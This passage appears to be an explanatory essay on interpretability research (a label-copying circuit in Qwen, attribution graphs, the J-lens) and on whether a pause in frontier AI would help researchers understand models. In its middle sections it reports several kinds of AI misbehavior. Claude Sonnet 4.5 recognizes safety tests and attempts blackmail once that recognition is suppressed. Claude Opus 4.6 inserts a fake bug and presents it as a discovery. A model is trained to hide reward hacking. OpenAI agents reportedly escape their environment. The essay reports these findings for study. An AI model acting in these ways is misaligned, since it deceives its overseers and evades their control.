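3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them.
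4. Later heads and MLP layers turn most of what the readers collected into a prediction. Meanwhile, 24 "brake" heads lower the score of the label that appeared most recently.

The reader heads are induction heads that match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that attended to earlier lines of the same category, but could not reverse-engineer them. The brake heads resemble the negative name movers of GPT-2 small. Motifs from old models therefore helped explain a more general ability than any they had explained before, though the circuit still determines only one label at the end of a fixed kind of prompt.

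Two swaps showed where the model stores the information. Swapping the labels throughout a prompt reversed the answer, and in Qwen the attention values at the label positions in nine upper layers carried 86% of that effect. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class also shifted the answer, but through the attention keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

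The circuit also has a mechanism that limits when the readers act. With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label only about 20% of the time, but with six it did so 96% of the time. Early duplicate token heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and their signal affects how much attention the readers give to the first token of the prompt. That position is an attention sink, where heads put attention that they have no other use for. If the prompt contains *N* labels, *n* of which match, a reader's attention to the matching ones is

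$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{s}}$$

where *L* is the attention score of a matching label, *s* is that of the sink, *r* covers all other tokens and the labels that don't match have a score of 0. Suppose two of four labels match, *L* is 2, *r* is 1 and *s* is 3. The matching labels then get 39% of the attention. If the repetition signal lowers *s* to 1, they get 72%, although nothing about the labels has changed.

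With constants fitted for each head, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen, and it was fairly accurate on prompts with fewer examples per class. On longer prompts, it overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads. Each head gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to the matching labels, however many there are, and Gao and Gao could not explain why.

### Why this circuit needs so many heads

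Ablating 20 readers together lowered the right label's advantage by 0.74 nats (a factor of about two in relative probability), while the most important one accounted for only 0.09 nats. Ablating the brakes raised the advantage by 1.39 nats, but the model then favored whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao attribute this to the strength of the heads' outputs. Each reader head distinguishes the two classes, if weakly, but no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so an advantage of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In practice, more heads contribute. When the new sentence changes class, 46 heads produce 80% of the direct change in the answer.

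This sets a minimum but does not explain the actual number of readers. If strength were the only problem, amplifying a few readers should make the others unnecessary. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reversed only about half of that increase, so the removed heads must also supply something the other three lack.

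With 79 heads active at the end of the prompt, the circuit kept about 60% of the right label's advantage. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", 110 more heads also mattered. The full set of 189 did better than the intact model on invented labels, partly because many of the remaining heads reduce the right label's advantage. The set has seven times as many heads as the IOI circuit but is a similar share of its model, 16% of Qwen's heads compared with 18% of GPT-2 small's.

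These scores have the same weakness that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit's 87% score. When Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads. It did better only when the averages came from closely matched prompts.

Most of the steps carried over to SmolLM3 and Llama, though different heads carry them out. The repetition signal has a weaker effect in Llama, so Llama gives a label on 67% of prompts in which no label repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Ablating the duplicate token heads changed the signal in all three models, but had the predicted effect on the answer only in Qwen.

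Gao and Gao also found readers, brakes and a repetition signal in four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested these models on labels that contradict the meaning of the words, such as "food" for sentences about animals. The smallest model had no clear preference between the meaning and the examples, while the largest followed the examples. As the models became better at following the examples, the heads that hold back a word's usual meaning also grew stronger. Here, a behavior that seems specific to larger models comes from a change in the balance between parts that small models already have.

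The account covers tasks with two classes, short sentences, and at most 12 examples. It also holds for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, where the 189 attention heads found in the original model kept 79% of the part of the label preference that follows the examples. The account does not explain how the tuned version follows instructions.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the paper traced several things, including hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual circuits.

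One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains "Texas", so the model had worked out an intermediate fact. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation leaves out part of the computation.

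The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples were mostly successes. They didn't need to know anything about GPT-2 small's circuits to build the graphs. They did use methods from earlier work, including transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues had developed on models such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. They also adopted the earlier practice of testing an explanation by changing the model's internal state.

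### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, a month after Potts wrote of having no safety success story to cite. The model showed no misaligned behavior on tests that earlier models had sometimes failed. But it often identified them as tests, so the result might not apply to real use.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes when it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features that became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers subtracted from the model's activations the directions associated with recognizing a test, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and its measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. Transformer reports that the model still behaved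 at least as well as earlier Claude models.

This is one of the clearest practical uses of a model's internals, because behavior alone had given a misleadingly good result. It required only a direction and a way to subtract it, without tracing the circuit by which Sonnet 4.5 recognizes a test, and the result doesn't explain how the model does so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* adds that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in real use.

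### The J-lens and J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new method for reading such internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final residual stream at that position and every later one. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts and passed the result through the unembedding $W_U$:

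$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the ordinary logit lens. $J_\ell$ corrects for differences in how the layers store information. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. The J-lens also gives readable results earlier in the network, though roughly the first third remains mostly unreadable.

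The J-lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can describe. Describing an activation this way resembles using a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction is already labeled with a token. Researchers tested a reading by swapping one direction for another, which is a form of activation patching.

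In one experiment, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 copy an unrelated sentence while silently calculating 3² − 2. The J-lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number was in the copied sentence. These numbers were steps in a separate calculation, unlike the next-word guesses that the logit lens had shown in GPT-2.

In a further experiment, the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of its variance but had a disproportionate effect on what the model reported. The researchers told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then replaced this part of the item's representation with the same part of another item's. The new item reached the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation, rescaled to the same strength.

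The team also repeated the test-recognition experiment on six blackmail prompts, running each 30 times. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Sonnet 4.5 then called the situation a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most of the remaining runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The intervention may have worked partly by making those words harder to write, since a model that has written "this is a test" may reason differently afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show precisely how much silent recognition contributes.

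The J-lens was more useful than the logit lens on a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system scoring its answers, and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither. However, the J-lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it shows which concepts are present but not how the model arrived at them. It builds on a method first tried on GPT-2, but not on any of the published circuits.

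### Behavior that GPT-2 small lacks

Research on GPT-2 small cannot reveal the mechanism of a behavior that the model does not have. OpenAI trained it only to continue web text, so when a prompt contains an instruction, the model usually continues the text instead of carrying out the instruction. It can read at most 1,024 tokens and was not trained to solve problems through long written reasoning. It also doesn't recognize safety tests or deceive people to achieve a goal.

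In one of Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed plans and "fake" as it chose to add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. Models have also continued to recognize tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

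Training a model to act as an assistant also changes how it processes text. Anthropic compared a Claude model trained this way with its base model, using a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the point where the user said the pain was gone, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the assistant model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models never had this kind of training, so researchers cannot use them to study its effects.

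Small models can still help if researchers train them to show the relevant behavior. Gao and Gao trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters to label sentences from examples. It learned to use repetition as a signal only when unrepeated labels were an unreliable basis for answering in the training data. This supports an explanation for why larger models have such a signal. The approach works for a skill that fits into a tiny network, but nobody has shown that it can produce realistic strategic deception.

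Unlike GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 comes in instruction-tuned versions, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved on from it as well. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, gives two reasons that concern the models. Gemma 3 is more advanced, which should let researchers analyze more complex behavior, and the new release covers chat models more thoroughly. Every sparse autoencoder trained on a base model has a counterpart tuned for the chat version, whereas the first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of one instruction-tuned model.

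The new release for Gemma 3 draws on much of what researchers had learned from older models. Researchers used a version of the Matryoshka method in training, which reduces feature absorption. The latents did not carry over because each dictionary describes one layer of one model, so researchers had to train new dictionaries and interpret their latents.

Google DeepMind released its sparse autoencoders mainly for others to use. They cover every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, as do its transcoders. Its cross-layer transcoders cover only the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter sizes. Google DeepMind warns that tracing circuits in the bigger models can require a great deal of computation, and it suggests using smaller dictionaries for them, although larger ones give a richer analysis.

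## What the record says about a research pause

Google DeepMind had to train new dictionaries for Gemma 3 because the old ones described only Gemma 2. Such repeated work is one basis for the catch-up argument for pausing frontier AI. Companies replace their models before anyone has finished studying them, so understanding falls further behind. If companies stopped training more capable models, researchers could keep working on the same ones and close the gap.

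GPT-2 small gives some reason to doubt that a pause would let interpretability research catch up. The model's weights have not changed since February 2019, and researchers still cannot explain most of what it does. If constant change in models were the main obstacle, they should have caught up with this one years ago. The main obstacle must be something else, which a pause might not remove.

The objection applies only to the claim that understanding lags because models keep changing. Some people make a weaker claim, that research takes time and the world needs more time before dangerous models arrive. The research on GPT-2 small cannot refute that claim, though it suggests that the time needed could be long.

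### The debate in 2023

In 2023, commenters in an online discussion disagreed about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, that nobody knows what goes on inside large neural networks. One defended the claim, arguing that no living person could write by hand the algorithms these networks have learned. Another thought this standard too strict, since people can know a video game very well without being able to program it. They were discussing large networks in general, but their disagreement also affects the objection from GPT-2. Nobody could write GPT-2 small by hand either, but by the looser standard, researchers understand parts of it quite well and can explain some of its mistakes.

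In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, the nonprofit that released Pythia, argued against a pause partly because it would limit the feedback researchers get from models. Researchers see a model misbehave, try a correction and find out whether it worked. During a pause, they could do this only with models no more capable than GPT-4. Belrose thought people could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have little left to learn from them.

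Belrose also called the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 the last "pause". Alignment researchers had no capable general model to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory and argued about philosophy. According to Belrose, the best-known group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such period, in which people would keep believing plausible but false ideas because nobody could test them.

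This claim is about alignment research as a whole, and the work on GPT-2 small only partly supports it. Nearly all of that work was done after GPT-3 came out, when GPT-2 small was already out of date. Researchers could still use it to test ideas and reject false ones, such as the idea that a direction in an MLP layer encoded the order of two names. But they could not use it to study how models deceive or recognize safety tests, because it does neither.

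One commenter replied that very few people had worked on alignment before 2020, and that existing models offered plenty of experiments. Belrose answered that those years were a warning, and that the quality of research would fall considerably during a pause, even if it didn't return to pure theory. Another commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses on alignment and interpretability, enough for five years of work. Researchers have studied GPT-2 small for longer than that, but many publishable projects do not necessarily produce an explanation of the model.

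Another reply was that MIRI's failure does not show that newer approaches are better, since the problem may be too hard for both. People also disagreed about how long a pause would last. One supporter said any serious pause would continue until the world agreed on a solution to alignment. If people took a solution to require a full explanation of the most capable models, the experience with GPT-2 small suggests the pause could last for decades.

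Belrose doubted that alignment needs such an explanation. Developers can read and change every weight, and gradient descent, the usual training method, can push a network toward better behavior without anyone knowing how the network works. In the comments, Belrose called interpretability "icing on the cake" and was pessimistic about the usefulness of research on circuits. If Belrose is right, researchers could use a pause to align models they don't understand, and their trouble with GPT-2 small would matter much less. A commenter objected that a model might learn to behave well only in situations like those in training, and that current interpretability methods could not reliably distinguish such a model from one that behaves well everywhere.

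*Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a compromise called a surgical pause, whose main benefit would be to give alignment research time to catch up. Since this research works better with more advanced AI to experiment on, the best time for a six-month pause would be just before dangerous AI arrives. Six months is a short time for work on GPT-2 small. After the IOI paper of November 2022, researchers took most of a year to explain what one of the negative name mover heads the paper identified does on ordinary text.

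### The debate in 2025 and 2026

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years researchers would be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced AI, but he also thought that extremely capable systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that if export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought this might determine whether the methods were ready in time. This is a version of the weaker claim, since it depends on how much time researchers have and doesn't require models to stop changing.

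Anthropic went further in a post on June 4, 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), the company wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and society could keep up. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the proposal's premise that self-improving AI systems might escape human control. This argument concerns whether a pause is necessary and leaves open how much researchers would learn during one.

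In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate their pace until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. That month, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face.

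These statements are about alignment in general, not GPT-2. Commenters online argued in more detail about whether work on current models would help with later ones. One compared aligning far more capable AI now to making jet airliners safe when only propeller planes exist. Another replied that researchers cannot yet make the propeller planes safe, and wanted companies to stop until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing models. Researchers do not yet broadly agree that they understand even GPT-2 small.

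In a related exchange, a commenter supposed that a safety method might have a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. It would then have about a 32% chance of still working after four generations, so researchers would need to keep testing it on newer models. Someone replied that a method with a steady risk of failure is not good enough, and that people should use a pause to look for principles that hold for any model. They considered scaled-down experiments an important test of such principles. Old models could be useful for these tests, since a principle that fails on GPT-2 small does not hold for every model.

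### Four explanations

The table lists several possible reasons why researchers made limited progress on GPT-2 small, and what we would expect to see if each were the main obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Expected with a fixed model | What happened with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep changing | Results add up until they explain most of the model | Results on one task added up, but most of the model remains unexplained |
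| Researchers lack the right ideas | Long stalls, then sudden progress on old and new models alike | Researchers had no good way to break up MLP layers until they began using sparse autoencoders in 2023 |
| Too few people work on it | Progress in proportion to effort, with easy questions left over | Basic checks remained undone, but extra work on one circuit brought limited gains |
| Old models are too weak | Good explanations of simple behavior, and none of deception | No findings about strategic deception, and incomplete explanations of simple behavior |

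Changing models make extra work for researchers, such as building new dictionaries for Gemma 3, but change doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. GPT-2 small is fixed, and researchers still don't understand most of it. ARC only partly understands its network of 432 parameters, which is also fixed.

Amodei's account of the field supports the second explanation in the table, a lack of ideas. Superposition blocked progress until researchers found that sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, could separate the mixed concepts. The work needed neither a newer model nor much computing power, so someone could have tried it on GPT-2 small in 2019. Later disappointments with sparse autoencoders also suggest that researchers still lack good enough methods.

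However, with more researchers, someone might have come up with this idea sooner. Amodei says that the field needs many more researchers and that much of the work does not require huge amounts of computing power. Some work on GPT-2 small was also left unfinished. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check from the weights why some heads in their circuit behave as they do. If each of the other 143 heads needed a study like the one of head 10.7, a large team could complete those studies, but it would still have to explain the MLP layers and how all the parts work together.

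A shortage of people does not explain everything. Four years of re-testing the IOI circuit suggest that more effort with the same methods brings diminishing returns, at least on a single task. To measure how much more people would help, we would need to know how many hours researchers have spent on GPT-2 small and on which problems.

Belrose's argument is a reason to study stronger models, since findings about old, weak ones may be of little use for safety. But the weakness of old models does not explain why the findings about them are incomplete. Explaining how GPT-2 small predicts the next word does not require the model to be capable of deception, yet researchers have found it hard.

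None of the four explanations covers the possibility that no short explanation of the model exists. In an online discussion that did refer to GPT-2, one commenter compared a small network of that kind to the 400 million lines of code in Microsoft's desktop software. In this view, the network is a collection of special rules, which has to be huge because the text it models is so varied. Hendrycks and Hiscott had made a similar argument about frontier models. Another commenter replied that such software also depends on a few simple ideas that programmers reuse, and that someone who knows them can change one part without learning the details of the rest. If the first commenter is right, researchers could explain particular behaviors during a pause but would probably never explain the whole model in terms a person could follow.

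A shortage of ideas seems to explain the slow progress better than changing models do. But different obstacles can be hard to tell apart while progress is stalled. In 2022, researchers struggling with superposition could not have known whether they needed a new idea, more people or a stronger model. One commenter suggested that companies could simply end a pause if alignment research turned out to need more advanced AI, but perhaps no one would know whether it did.

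### Why GPT-2 was not a test of a pause

GPT-2 small stayed the same while companies kept releasing stronger models, and many researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, switched to studying those. In a real pause, the most capable models would remain so, and researchers would have less reason to stop studying them. One commenter expected a pause of several years to attract an enormous number of people to safety work, partly because companies could make money from the systems once they were safe enough. Another doubted that such a fragile agreement would last that long.

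Researchers have also had good tools for much less than seven years. They published the first full circuit in GPT-2 small in late 2022, began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023, and could not decompose a complete language model's weights until 2026. If understanding depends on such tools, the useful part of the period is closer to three years. A critic could answer that the moving target then matters even less, because the main obstacle was a lack of tools.

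Researchers also chose tasks that they expected to solve. IOI has a short solution, so it is not surprising that Wang and colleagues found a shallow mechanism. GPT-2 small may contain deeper mechanisms that nobody has looked for. Selection may also make the methods look better than they are, because researchers are less likely to publish a failed search for a circuit.

Researchers did most of this work before AI systems could help much, and the strongest help now comes from frontier models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. AI agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using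 about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

No such reliable score exists for GPT-2 small. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the faithfulness of a single circuit, and agents that optimized a poor measure could produce many explanations that score well but are wrong. It is therefore easier for agents to add a lot of research time than to settle what counts as understanding. Agents are also getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone off course, and had another model judge whether Claude suggested a better next step than the person's. Anthropic's best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked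 moments where the person's choice could be improved, so the figures do not show that Claude has better judgment in general.

### A different model to freeze

A pause in late 2026 would stop development at models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Researchers could study worrying behavior in the systems that show it. They would also have tools that nobody had in 2019 and AI agents to run experiments.

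However, they would have much more to explain. Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small have about 25,000 latents per layer. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model by Anthropic's standards, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. And if researchers used frontier models to study frontier models, they would depend on help from systems they didn't yet know they could trust.

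A pause could repeat what happened with GPT-2 small only if people outside the companies had access to the frozen weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. One commenter thought that during a pause, many other groups would soon have models as capable as today's best. Another asked how companies could share their models for safety research without also helping people make models more capable. If companies did not share them, a few teams inside each company would do most of the research, and outsiders could not re-test it as they re-tested the IOI circuit.

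The systems built on these models could also keep changing after training stopped. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that language models do better when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that cheaper hardware makes this more practical. GPU performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Interpretability experiments would become cheaper too, but researchers would be studying fixed weights inside systems that could do more each year.
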